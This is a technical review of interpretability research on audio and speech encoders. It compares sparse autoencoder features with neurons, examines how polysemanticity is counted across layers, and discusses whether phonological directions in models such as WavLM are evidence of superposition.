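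Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much worse a classifier distinguished American from British accents when it used sparse features instead of the original vectors. At the strictest sparsity setting, its F1-score fell by 16 to 20 percentage points for EnCodec at 6 kilobits per second, but by only 3 to 9 points for DAC, another codec. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the number of active features was proportional to the length of the vector, which gave EnCodec 7 and DAC 52. However, EnCodec at 1.5 kilobits per second also had 7 and lost only 7 to 10 points, so the number of active features can't fully explain the difference.

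These results suggest that sparse features suit some encoders better than others. HuBERT is trained to predict cluster labels for masked audio, so it can discard much of the detail. EnCodec has to keep the detail needed to reconstruct the recording, much of which is present all the time. A few directions may not be enough to describe what an encoder has stored.

### Neurons and sparse features on the same model

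No published study appears to compare feed-forward neurons with sparse features in the same audio encoder using the same labels. The three closest studies compare sparse features with the coordinates of a layer's output, which has no privileged basis, so their baseline is weaker than neurons would be.

Aparin and colleagues made one such comparison with recordings of people saying the names of letters. They ranked the sparse features of HuBERT's ninth layer by how well each separated one vowel from the others, then ranked the layer's original coordinates the same way. In both cases, the best one or two were enough to recognise a vowel with high accuracy, so the sparse features had no clear advantage. But the test was easy, because it had only five speakers and fewer training recordings than sparse features. With so many candidates, a few would separate the recordings well by chance.

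*Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* (2025) made a broader comparison of the AST, HuBERT, WavLM and the self-supervised music model MERT. It used VocalSet, which contains ten hours of 20 professional singers demonstrating techniques such as vibrato and trills. The study averaged each layer's output over each recording and encoded the resulting 768 numbers as 2,048 sparse features. Classifiers could identify the singing technique about as well from the sparse features as from the original numbers. For the AST, this held until 95% of the features were inactive, and accuracy dropped sharply only at 99%, when about 20 were still active.

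The study then used both kinds of unit to predict 88 measurements of the voice, including pitch, loudness and roughness. Sparse features didn't improve predictions of the ten best-predicted measurements, but those predictions required fewer dimensions. The study measures this with "completeness", a score close to 1 when a prediction relies on only one or a few dimensions.

This is the best evidence from audio encoders that sparse features concentrate information, but part of the gain comes from the method. According to the study, completeness is expected to rise when fewer dimensions are active and the information stays the same. The usual formula also gives larger dictionaries higher scores. If a measurement depends equally on 20 dimensions, its completeness is 0.55 with 768 dimensions in total and 0.61 with 2,048.

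*AR&D* reports the largest advantage for sparse features. It studied the language-model part of Qwen2-Audio, a system that answers questions about sound. It applied the same labelling procedure to sparse features and to the original coordinates, then compared the resulting concept names with the labels of a collection of everyday sounds. The F1-score was 0.60 for sparse features and 0.08 for coordinates. Experts who listened to the clips rated the names for sparse features 4.29 out of 5 on average, and those for coordinates 2.13.

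Selection may explain some of this gap. *AR&D* kept the 5,000 units with the most coherent clips, which is the best 15% of the 32,768 sparse features in an eightfold expansion. The model has only 4,096 coordinates per vector, so the same rule would keep them all. The F1-score for sparse features also fell from 0.60 to 0.42 when *AR&D* chose example clips by average activation alone, without considering how much of each clip activated the feature. Even that is five times the score for coordinates, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the result may not hold for an audio encoder.

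The missing comparison between neurons and sparse features would not be hard to run. HuBERT-large has 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward block, the same number as Parra's sparse features. Researchers could score both sets against the same phonemes in TIMIT's labels, with the same threshold and the same number of candidates.

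## Whether the number of concepts per neuron changes with depth

The three views differ on how the number of concepts per neuron should change with depth. If masked prediction keeps neurons mixed, the number should stay about the same. *AND* found a flat trend in frozen BEATs, while neurons in the AST became more focused in deeper layers. If many neurons detect a single acoustic property, the number should be close to one for those neurons at any depth. The third view makes no firm prediction, because a neuron's axis can overlap with any number of feature directions.

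To test these predictions, researchers have to estimate how many concepts each neuron responds to. They can do this in several ways, and the method they choose can determine whether the estimate rises or falls with depth.

### One neuron, several counts

In a probing set with 40 clips each of dogs, coughs, rain and sirens, a hypothetical neuron might be active on 80% of the dog clips, 60% of the cough clips, and 10% each of the rain and siren clips.

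To compute the entropy score that Kawamura and colleagues use, one first divides these percentages by their sum, which gives shares of 0.5, 0.375, 0.0625 and 0.0625. The entropy of these shares is 1.06 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Raising e to this power gives an effective number of classes of 2.9, meaning that about 2.9 equally active classes would have the same entropy. Counting the classes on which the neuron is active at least half the time gives 2 instead.

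The cluster rule in *AND* depends on the captions of the five clips with the highest activations. The neuron is active on 64 clips, of which 32 are dogs and 24 are coughs. Suppose it responds equally strongly to every class, so that any five of the 64 clips are equally likely to be the top five. If captions of barks and coughs fall into separate clusters, at least four of the five clips share a cluster 24% of the time, so the neuron usually counts as uninterpretable. If K-means puts both in one cluster of short, harsh sounds, the neuron counts as interpretable 89% of the time.

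| Way of counting | Result for the same neuron |
|---|---|
| Classes with any activity | 4 |
| Effective number of classes, from the entropy | 2.9 |
| Classes with at least 50% activity | 2 |
| Classes with at least 70% activity | 1 |
| Cluster rule, barks and coughs in separate clusters | Usually uninterpretable |
| Cluster rule, barks and coughs in one cluster | Usually interpretable |

Two of these counts can show opposite trends in the same network. Suppose the neuron above comes from a late layer, while a typical neuron in an early layer is active on 30% of the clips in every class. The effective number of classes, calculated from entropy, falls with depth from 4 to 2.9, while the number of classes above a 50% cut-off rises from 0 to 2. The late neuron is more selective, which lowers the entropy, but it also responds more reliably to its preferred classes, which brings them above the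 cut-off.

### What the counts in *AND* measure

*AND* treats a falling number of adjectives in the AST as a sign of focus, but concludes that the neurons of frozen BEATs are more diverse even though they have fewer adjectives overall.

The ambiguity arises because the adjectives describe only what a neuron's top clips share. Five recordings of alarm clocks might produce "loud", "high-pitched" and "repetitive", while a mix of three barks and two sirens might produce only "loud". A neuron whose clips share nothing would get no adjectives and so would count as having no concepts, even though it may be the most polysemantic neuron in the layer.

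If that were the full explanation, the AST's deeper neurons would be more mixed, but by the cluster rule they are less mixed. Descriptions of deeper neurons may also name sources instead of qualities. For example, "dogs barking" is precise but contains no adjective that describes sound. *AND* also counted nouns and verbs when choosing neurons to switch off, but reported only adjectives by block. Plotting each neuron's adjective count against the number of its top clips that share a cluster, separately for each network, would show whether neurons with few adjectives tend to be focused or mixed.

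The cluster rule measures mixing better, although it doesn't count a neuron's concepts either. The share of neurons that fail the rule can also be too low to show a trend. On the GTZAN music clips, at most 20% of neurons failed when the rule required four of the five clips to share a cluster, which left little room for a decline. Requiring all five clips to share a cluster made the contrast between the AST and frozen BEATs clearer.

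The algorithm in the appendix of *AND* doesn't match this rule. It lists the clusters of the sentences in each caption, takes the overlap of all five lists, and passes the neuron if the overlap has at least four entries. A neuron with four top clips about animals and one about water passes the rule in the text but fails the algorithm, because the water caption has no animal sentence, which leaves the overlap empty. Even a neuron whose five captions each had one animal sentence would fail, because the overlap would contain "animal" only once. To pass, a neuron would need at least four sentences in every caption to belong to clusters that also appear in all the others.

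The published results fit the rule in the text better than the printed algorithm. *AND* reports similar trends when it uses the top 20 clips and requires all 20 to share a cluster. Under the printed algorithm, each clip's caption would need at least 20 matching sentences, so almost every neuron would fail and there would be no trend. The algorithm probably contains a notation error, and the released code should show which rule produced the curves.

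The choice of units matters more for depth. *AND* analyses "all linear layer neurons", and its appendix divides those of the AST into 22,612 with the label "loud" and 32,734 without it, or 55,346 in total. The feed-forward neurons account for only 36,864 of these. The total matches exactly if each block contributes its 3,072 feed-forward neurons, the 768 outputs of the feed-forward block and the 768 outputs of the attention part, and the classifier adds 50:

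12 × (3,072 + 768 + 768) + 50 = 55,346

If this reconstruction is right, a third of the units in each block are coordinates that feed into the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Including them could hide a trend among the feed-forward neurons. For example, if the share of uninterpretable units fell by 10 percentage points among the feed-forward neurons from the first block to the last, but rose by 20 among the other units, the overall share would stay the same. Kawamura and colleagues count only feed-forward neurons, as do Lin and colleagues in their work on property neurons and the later study of speaker information.

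### Classes per neuron in M2D

The published averages for M2D also allow a rough estimate of how many classes each class-specific neuron belongs to. For ESC-50, the average is at least 2.6. For the six languages in VoxForge, it is higher. M2D has an average of 199.2 neurons per language, or about 1,195 neuron-language pairs. The entropy filter keeps only the 369 neurons with the lowest entropy (1% of 36,864), so each neuron used must belong to at least 3.2 languages on average, even though the filter is meant to find neurons specific to a few. The same calculation gives at least 1.7 for the supervised network.

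The table extends this arithmetic to other datasets where the number of classes is clear. Kawamura and colleagues don't report these figures themselves.

| Dataset | Classes | Neurons kept by the entropy filter, at most | Minimum classes per neuron, M2D | Minimum classes per neuron, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 9 octaves | 369 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| VoxForge | 6 languages | 369 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
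| GISE-51 | 51 sound events | 737 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| CREMA-D | 6 emotions | 369 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| GTZAN | 10 genres | 369 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

These calculations rest on assumptions about the filters that can't be checked against the code, because the preprint has only a placeholder for the link. One assumption is that the 1% refers to all neurons. If it refers to those left after removing the 5% least active, the filter keeps 350 neurons and the minimum for languages rises from 3.2 to 3.4.

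The last cut-off, the highest 5% of activation probabilities, may apply to the whole network rather than only to the 369 neurons. The published averages support this, because 369 neurons and six languages make 2,214 possible pairings, and 5% of those would average only about 18 neurons per language instead of 199. If the averages leave out classes that have no neurons, including those classes would lower the supervised figures for GISE-51 and GTZAN.

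The results for emotions suggest large differences between classes that the averages don't show. With an average of 172 neurons per emotion, two emotions must share at least 64 on average. Kawamura and colleagues report that anger and happiness share only 22, yet they single out this pair for sharing relatively many. They measure sharing relative to the size of the two sets, so both statements can be true if anger and happiness have few neurons and the other emotions have many. The count of 22 may also exclude neurons that anger and happiness share with other emotions.

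Minimums are not enough to establish that M2D's neurons are more mixed than the supervised network's. If the last filter rejects more of the supervised network's neurons, those that remain could belong to as many classes as M2D's. A neuron that belongs to several classes may also represent only one concept. For example, a neuron active on four neighbouring octaves may simply respond to low notes.

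This count combines all 12 layers, but Kawamura and colleagues recorded each neuron's layer, so they already have the data to repeat the count for each layer.

### Speech, music and environmental features by layer

Aparin and colleagues do compare layers, but they use sparse features instead of neurons. To find which features of HuBERT and Whisper specialise in speech, music or environmental sounds, they measured how often each feature is active in each domain, both as a share of frames and as a share of clips with at least one activation. They assigned a feature to a domain if its share there was higher than in every other domain compared, by at least 4 percentage points for frames or 30 for clips. They compared the three domains all together and in pairs.

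When counted by clips, between 20% and 28% of Whisper's features specialise in music, with a peak around layer 5. The share specialising in speech peaks at about 13% in the middle layers, then drops to a few percent by layer 7. Between layers 6 and 7, this share falls when counted by clips but rises from about 2% to 3.5% when the same features are counted by frames.

Aparin and colleagues suggest that the later layer represents speech more locally. Two hypothetical features show how the thresholds produce such a split. Suppose every clip lasts ten seconds (500 frames) and a feature's activity in one frame is independent of its activity in the others.

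| | Feature P | Feature Q |
|---|---|---|
| Active in speech frames | 5% | 0.5% |
| Active in music frames | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Active at least once in speech clips | 100% | 92% |
| Active at least once in music clips | 92% | 5% |
| Result by frames | Speech | Unassigned |
| Result by clips | Unassigned | Speech |

Feature P is ten times as active in speech as in music, but over 500 frames it is active at least once in almost every clip of either kind. Feature Q is even more selective, but it is active too rarely to pass the frame threshold. If features in Whisper's layer 6 are more like Q and those in layer 7 more like P, the two counts will move in opposite directions between the layers. Because the average feature is active in only 0.8% of frames, many very selective features must fail the frame threshold.

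Few features at any depth are specific to environmental sounds. HuBERT has almost none, and Whisper has a few, mainly when features are counted by frames. Most features that respond more to environmental sounds than to speech also respond to music. For example, a feature for a sharp metallic sound may count as a music feature because cymbals activate it more often than falling pans do.

The search for single features that match a label shows a clearer trend. In HuBERT, features for whispering appeared only in layers 1 to 5, and features for laughter only in layers 1 to 6. Features for sighs and sneezes appeared in layers 1 to 7 in both models. HuBERT's deepest layers apparently have no single feature for any of these sounds, which is the opposite of what we would expect if units became cleaner detectors of nameable sounds with depth. However, the deep layers may have cleaner units for speech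 sounds, which these labels don't cover.

### Phonemes, words and pitch in speech encoders

Researchers usually study speech encoders by training a probe on a whole layer instead of examining its neurons. Pasad and colleagues established much of this approach in 2021 and 2023. According to *AND*, they used correlations to measure what each layer represents and found that deeper layers of HuBERT and WavLM contain richer information about phonemes and words. Later work shows that this increase often stops before the last layer.

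In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) trained a linear classifier to identify the phoneme in each frame from the output of a single layer. The table gives its accuracy at selected layers.

| Layer | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

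Accuracy rises with depth and then levels off in HuBERT, but in wav2vec 2.0 it rises and then drops. Comparing only the first and last layers of wav2vec 2.0 would suggest that accuracy barely changes with depth. The number of concepts per neuron could also peak in the middle layers, so a study would need to measure it at every layer.

Classifiers identify words most accurately, at over 90%, from layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. A classifier could do this just by recognising phonemes, so Huo and Dunbar subtracted each phoneme's estimated average vector from the frames. The classifier still identified words well. Even after they subtracted the average for each sequence of three phonemes, it performed far above the baselines for most words in the best layers. These layers therefore represent something about the word beyond the sounds at that moment. A neuron there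 could respond both to a vowel and to words containing it, and a study that used only phoneme labels would miss the response to words.

Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, trained both models from scratch and probed every layer during training. After training, HuBERT's phoneme score was 0.68 in the first three layers, 0.75 in layers 7 to 10 and 0.72 in the last two. Huo and Dunbar's results don't show this small decline in the last layers. The two studies used different recordings, probes and trained copies of the model, and Tanibata and colleagues' score gives rare phonemes as much weight as common ones.

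The layers in which researchers find neurons for a concept may depend on how they define it, as with pitch. Tanibata and colleagues could predict pitch in hertz best from layer 1 in both models, and in HuBERT the fit (R², where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.89 in layer 1 to about 0.69 in layer 8. When they instead predicted whether the pitch was high or low for that speaker, scores were between about 0.80 and 0.86 in every layer, with a slight peak in the middle. A researcher who labels neurons by frequency may therefore find pitch neurons mainly in the early layers, while one who labels them by the speaker's own range may find them throughout.

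The training targets also change the depth at which information is easiest to read. HuBERT trains in two stages with the same architecture and type of training, but the second stage starts from new random weights and uses new cluster labels as targets. After 250,000 steps in each stage, phonemes were easiest to identify from layer 5 in the first stage and layer 9 in the second. BEATs also trains in rounds with new targets, so its neurons might show a different trend after the first round than after the third. Repeating the cluster count from *AND* on BEATs after each of these rounds would show how far one flat curve applies to self-supervised encoders in general.

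A probing classifier that reads a whole layer doesn't measure how many concepts each neuron represents, because it could do equally well whether or not the layer's neurons specialise.

### Evidence from image networks and audio decoders

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) directly compares polysemanticity in the third and fourth main stages of ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on labelled images. The result is the reverse of the AST's. In ResNet-50, a channel plays the role of a neuron.

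Each channel's score is based on the 50 image patches that activated it most, sorted into two to five clusters. The score combines three measures: how well separated the clusters are, how closely they match the image classes, and how clearly each cluster matches one text description. Each measure is compared with the value expected by chance and converted to a number between 0 and 1, and the three numbers are multiplied. The later stage scored much higher, with a median above the earlier stage's 75th percentile.

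A channel scores higher on this index if it has several groups of triggers that people can name. The strongest channels in the earlier stage responded to textures such as fur and stripes, and those in the later stage to things such as dog faces and car wheels. A channel that responds to two unrelated textures may score low because textures fit image classes and text descriptions poorly. The later stage's higher scores could therefore mean that its concepts are easier to name, rather than that each channel has more of them.

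Gupta and Kumar's calibration also has a problem. To estimate how well the clusters would separate by chance, they rotated all of a channel's patch vectors together. This leaves the distances between vectors unchanged, so the rotated vectors should get the same score as the originals, apart from random variation in the clustering. Yet they report that this score perfectly separates real channels from the chance baseline in the later stage. They also give two different figures for the success of the full index in that stage, 0.599 in the text and 0.987 in a table. Guessing would score 0.5. Even for ResNet-50, the comparison is therefore weak evidence that polysemanticity increases with depth.

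Still, the result is worth comparing with an earlier one that *AND* cites in support of its own. In ResNet18, a smaller network of the same family, descriptions of deeper neurons contained fewer adjectives, which *AND* takes to mean that these neurons are narrower. Two supervised image networks with similar designs thus seem to change in opposite directions with depth when measured differently.

*Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders* (McCallum and Grierson, 2026) found a similar disagreement within the same networks. The study measured how the layers of RAVE, a system for generating music, represent pitch, tempo and two properties of the spectrum. When the researchers tested how well a layer's neurons together predicted each property, the middle layers did best for all four. When they correlated single neurons with each property, the strongest results for three of the four were towards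 the end of the network.

RAVE's decoder turns a compressed code into sound, so its last layers are the closest to the waveform, while in an encoder the first layers are. The single-neuron result would therefore correspond to an encoder's early layers, which is also where Tanibata and colleagues could best predict pitch in hertz. No one has tested whether this analogy holds for neurons in encoders.

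### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would vary only the training. M2D and the supervised network that Kawamura and colleagues compared are a good start because they share an architecture. Researchers would need to add an untrained copy and a version of M2D fine-tuned on labels. They would also need several copies of each network, with different random initializations, to measure how much the curves vary by chance.

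Researchers comparing layers should count only the 3,072 feed-forward neurons in each layer and report residual stream coordinates separately. They should also adjust for how often neurons are active. If late neurons are active more often, any fixed threshold will count more classes for them. One remedy is to treat each neuron as active only on the 5% of frames where its output is highest, so that neurons at every depth have the same amount of activity to distribute among the classes.

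The clips should contain isolated sounds from speech, music and the environment, with labels that mark when each sound occurs. Forty clips per class, as in ESC-50, are too few. If a neuron is active on half the clips of a class, the 95% margin of error on that estimate is about 15 percentage points with 40 clips and 5 with 400.

For each neuron, the researchers could then proceed in four steps:

1. Count the classes that activate the neuron more than they would if the class labels were shuffled, with a correction for the number of classes tested.
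2. Look for an acoustic property that those classes share, such as a sudden onset or a narrow range of pitch.
3. Play new synthetic sounds that vary only this property. If they change the neuron's activation as expected, and the classes no longer differ once the property is held constant, merge those classes into one concept.
4. Report the number of concepts that remain, along with the effective number of classes and the number above a cut-off fixed in advance.

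The method also needs a test with a known answer. Researchers could take two neurons from the same layer that each respond to a single concept, rescale their outputs to the same range and add them together. The method should find both concepts in the resulting artificial neuron. If it finds them in late layers but not in early ones, a trend with depth may come from the method. This could happen, for example, if captions or class names describe early neurons badly.

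If masked prediction preserves mixing while training on labels reduces it, the number of concepts per neuron should stay level with depth in M2D and fall in the supervised and fine-tuned networks. The fall should be larger than the variation between copies of the same network. Comparing M2D with its untrained copy would show whether its neurons were as mixed before training. If the apparent mixing comes mostly from class names, many neurons with several classes should have only one concept after the third step, in both early and late layers. If different ways of counting concepts still give trends in different directions, no single statement about how the number changes with depth would hold for all of them.

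## Whether polysemantic neurons are evidence of superposition

Even a reliable count of the concepts per neuron would not explain why a neuron responds to more than one. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because neurons can also mix features when the layer has enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

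*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a research note on neural networks in general, treats polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as one hypothesis about its cause. The hypothesis is that features correspond to directions and that there are more features than dimensions. The note describes three situations in which neurons look polysemantic although at least one part of this hypothesis is false. The features may be at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons, the network may represent them non-linearly, or it may use a code that has no separate features.

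The cause of polysemanticity affects how many directions researchers need to look for. If a layer's features are at right angles to each other, some rotation of the coordinate system gives each feature its own axis, so researchers need no more directions than there are neurons. If the layer is in superposition, no rotation can do this, and they need a larger set of directions, such as the dictionary of an SAE.

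### Two features at 45 degrees to two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, barks and sirens. In the simplest arrangement, each neuron responds to one of them. Shi and colleagues illustrate the alternative by rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees:

| Sound | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bark | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Siren | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both | 0 | 1.41 |

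Both neurons now respond to both sounds. Neuron 2 gives the same output for a bark as for a siren, so a researcher would call it polysemantic. But the layer stores only two features in two dimensions, and their directions are still at right angles. The strength of the bark is the sum of the two outputs multiplied by 0.71, and the strength of the siren is the second output minus the first, also multiplied by 0.71. Both values are exact even when the sounds occur together, whereas the five features in the pentagon interfere with each other.

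The table contains a negative output, which a ReLU would set to zero. Neuron 1 could avoid this by outputting 1 when neither sound is present, so that a siren lowers its output to 0.29. Without such a baseline, a neuron that never goes negative can't respond to two features whose directions are exactly perpendicular, because perpendicular directions without negative coordinates have no neuron in common. The example therefore fits the residual stream better than it fits feed-forward neurons.

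Feed-forward neurons can still mix features when a layer has no more features than neurons. If a bark produces the outputs (1, 0.5) in two neurons and a siren produces (0.5, 1), the feature directions overlap, but there are only two features. With outputs a and b, the bark's strength is (4a − 2b)/3. Shi and colleagues would call this superposition, because they use the word whenever feature directions overlap and one decoder can recover the features. To test the stronger claim that a layer has more features than dimensions, they count recoverable features per dimension. That number must exceed 1 for the claim to be true, and in this example it is 1.

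### Why training might leave neurons mixed

Applying a nonlinear function to each neuron encourages features to align with neurons during training, but this effect can be weak. If two features each occur independently in 5% of inputs, they coincide in only one input in 400. An arrangement that makes errors only when they coincide adds very little to the training loss, so random noise in training can outweigh the benefit of separating them. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes imperfect training as one of the most likely alternatives to superposition.

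Shi and colleagues describe a related result by Lecomte and colleagues, who studied small models with enough neurons for every feature. Random starting weights sometimes drew several features towards the same neuron, and regularisation or noise then kept them there. Lecomte and colleagues also observed this in trained models.

Mixing features may also help a network. If two properties usually occur together, one neuron can represent a weighted combination of both. The neurons that M2D shares between "train" and "wind" could be an example, if many train recordings contain wind noise.

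Some calculations require mixing too. The research note gives the example of a small ReLU network that has to multiply two numbers, x and y. One way to do this uses the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

so some neurons respond to the sum and others to the difference. A researcher who varied x and y separately would find that each neuron responds to both, though the problem has only two dimensions. Whether these neurons are really polysemantic depends on whether x + y counts as a feature.

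### Features that are not directions

If features are directions with varying strengths, multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number should change how strong the features are but not which ones are present. The research note cites an experiment on an image classifier in which such scaling changed the predicted label from "cougar" to "fire screen". The classifier may therefore represent some properties non-linearly, which could make single neurons look mixed. According to the note, linear features probably still explain most of what networks do, because linear probes work well and adding a direction to the activations often changes a model's behavior as expected.

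In the remaining case, the network uses something like a binary code. BEATs has to predict which of 1,024 codes belongs to a hidden patch. In principle, ten on-off neurons could identify any of them, because they have 1,024 combinations of states. Each neuron would be on for 512 codes, which might have nothing in common. There would be no separate features to find, unless every combination counts as a feature. Known constructions of this type often need extremely large or small weights, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce them, but a network that memorises a lot of arbitrary data might use something similar.

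The author has not demonstrated polysemanticity without superposition in a real model and thinks superposition probably causes a substantial part of polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues say no one has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained network. The mixed neurons that *AND* found in frozen BEATs are compatible with all of the explanations.

### Directions for speech sounds

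To distinguish between the explanations, researchers have to examine how features are arranged. The most detailed evidence on this comes from speech encoders. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested whether properties such as voicing and nasality correspond to directions in the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, which each have 24 transformer layers and were trained only on English speech.

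The test uses groups of four phones in which one pair differs in the same way as the other. For the pairs "b" and "p" and "d" and "t", which differ in voicing, the prediction is

vector("b") ≈ vector("p") + vector("d") − vector("t")

The vector for a phone is a layer's output averaged over the frames in which the phone occurs. An analogy succeeds if the calculated vector is more similar to a real "b" than a random other phone is, but less similar than another recording of "b" is. Choi and colleagues formed 236 analogies from the English speech in TIMIT and 468 from VoxAngeles, which covers 95 other languages. Together, the analogies tested 19 phonological features.

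| Representation | English | 95 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCC | 19% | 19% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows are baselines computed directly from the sound. MFCCs are a compact summary of its spectrum. WavLM's result is especially striking because 68% of the analogies from other languages include at least one phone missing from the English set.

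The table understates the MFCC baseline. When Choi and colleagues cut out each phone before computing the MFCCs, the success rate rose to 67% for English and 50% for the other languages. Both rates are higher than wav2vec 2.0's, and the rate for the other languages is also higher than HuBERT's. Some of the arithmetic is therefore already present in the sound.

The success criterion is also fairly easy to meet, because "p" may already be closer to "b" than a random phone is, before any arithmetic. Choi and colleagues avoided this problem with a second test, which checked whether the difference between "b" and "p" points the same way as the difference between "d" and "t". The speech models again did better than the spectral baselines, though the models' scores typically peaked in the middle layers rather than the final ones.

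Choi and colleagues also changed the strength of individual features. They computed a voicing vector by subtracting the average vector for unvoiced consonants from the average for voiced ones. They added multiples of it, from −5 to 5, to phones in WavLM's last layer and turned the result back into sound with a vocoder, a separate network. They did the same for seven other features. In all eight cases, acoustic measurements changed in the direction phonetics predicts. For example, adding more of the voicing vector to "b" made the voicing start earlier. The rounding vector also worked on the vowel in "see", although English has no rounded version of this vowel. Choi and colleagues used only one kind of vocoder, so some of the effects may come from it rather than from WavLM.

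This supports treating directions as a unit of analysis. Researchers can compute the vectors from averages over many recordings, and use them, without identifying any neuron. Choi and colleagues did not check whether a single neuron also tracks voicing.

### Why these directions do not show superposition

Nineteen features fit easily into the 1,024 dimensions of a layer's output. The English analogies involve 43 phones, and the differences between their average vectors span at most 42 dimensions.

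Some of the phonological vectors, such as those for nasality and voicing, point in similar directions. This overlap may not be a sign of superposition. Nasal consonants are almost always voiced, so the method can create the overlap even when the underlying features are at right angles.

Suppose an encoder gives voicing and nasality perpendicular directions of length 1. A set of equally common consonants contains three voiced nasals, ten other voiced consonants and ten unvoiced ones. All of the nasals are voiced but only half of the other consonants are, so the difference between the two averages contains half a unit of voicing:

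nasality vector = nasality + 0.5 × voicing

Similarly, three of the 13 voiced consonants are nasal but none of the unvoiced ones are:

voicing vector = voicing + 0.23 × nasality

These two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.64, although the encoder's own directions have a cosine similarity of 0. Choi and colleagues reasonably interpret the overlaps as meaningful phonological relationships, but the overlaps do not measure interference.

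*Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to neighbouring phones. A frame in the middle of a phone also carries information about the phones before and after it. If the encoder used the same voicing direction for all of them, we could not tell from the frame which phone was voiced.

To see how the encoder avoids this confusion, they took the central frame of each phone and computed separate vectors for five positions, from two phones earlier to two phones later. The voicing vector for the previous phone, for example, is the average over frames whose previous phone is voiced minus the average over frames whose previous phone is unvoiced. With eight features, this gave 40 vectors for WavLM's last layer. Vectors for different positions were approximately perpendicular, and the pattern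 of similarities among the eight vectors was much the same at every position. Vectors for positions farther from the current phone were shorter.

The encoder also appears to track where one phone ends and the next begins. As frames moved into a voiced phone, their similarity to the "next phone is voiced" vector fell and their similarity to the "current phone is voiced" vector rose. On average, the two curves crossed at the boundary that human annotators had marked.

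Choi and colleagues call these vectors "superposed", but they mean only that a frame's representation is a sum of them. Forty vectors can all be at right angles in 1,024 dimensions. Even two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of only about 0.03, so vectors can be nearly perpendicular without any special arrangement. The encoder also uses different directions for the same property at different positions, which is more informative.

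This is consistent with the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which represent features that occur together in perpendicular directions when there are enough dimensions. Nearly every frame of speech has both a current phone and a previous one, so their properties occur together. But an encoder without superposition could also represent these properties in perpendicular directions.

A practical test suggests that a few dozen directions capture much of the phonetic information in a frame. In *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each frame of WavLM points along at most 47 directions, and used these measurements to identify phones and their boundaries. In their experiments, less than a minute of transcribed speech was enough to set up the method.

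On datasets that differed from its training data, the boundary detector's boundary score averaged 72.0 out of 100, compared with 69.2 for the best of three fully fine-tuned versions of WavLM. On TIMIT, which provided the training data, the detector scored 80.0 and the best fine-tuned version scored 89.6. The detector also uses a spectrogram, so its scores are not due to the directions alone. The 47 directions are clearly useful, but they are a small fraction of 1,024.

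### Why the size of a dictionary is not a count of features

The size of an SAE's dictionary doesn't establish how many features a layer represents, because researchers choose that size. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues used dictionaries with eight sparse features per dimension, but they also tried a larger ratio that gives the same layer 32 per dimension.

Training doesn't correct a dictionary that is too large. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues in which the data form two clouds of points in a 100-dimensional space, so there are only two features to find. Yet a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed directions had a lower training loss than the best possible dictionary of two, over a wide range of sparsity penalties. With more directions, an SAE can reproduce individual points more closely, even if the extra directions correspond to nothing new. The release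 notes for Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for language models, likewise warn that 30 million learned directions would not establish that a model has 30 million features.

When Aparin and colleagues set EnCodec aside, they counted only the directions that an SAE uses. This number is somewhat better because it depends on the data, but it still isn't a count of features, because an SAE can split one feature among several directions and use all of them.

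Overlap between sparse features is not evidence of superposition either, because geometry makes it unavoidable. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit for the total squared overlap of d directions of length 1 in m dimensions:

d(d − m) / m

For any dictionary of 6,144 directions in 768 dimensions, the squared cosines between distinct directions must sum to at least 43,008 over all ordered pairs. The root-mean-square cosine is therefore at least 0.034, whatever the encoder has learned.

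### What would be evidence of superposition

The most direct evidence of superposition would be a layer with more recoverable features than dimensions. The last layer of WavLM has 1,024 dimensions, so a single decoder would have to recover at least 1,025 features from it to a stated accuracy.

The features also have to be independent. PanPhon, the database that supplies the phonological features, describes over 5,000 speech sounds with just 21 features. The recogniser built by Bharadwaj and colleagues can in principle output any of these sounds, so it has several times more possible outputs than WavLM has dimensions, but it computes them all from at most 47 directions. Counting each speech sound as a separate feature would make the layer appear to be in superposition when it needn't be.

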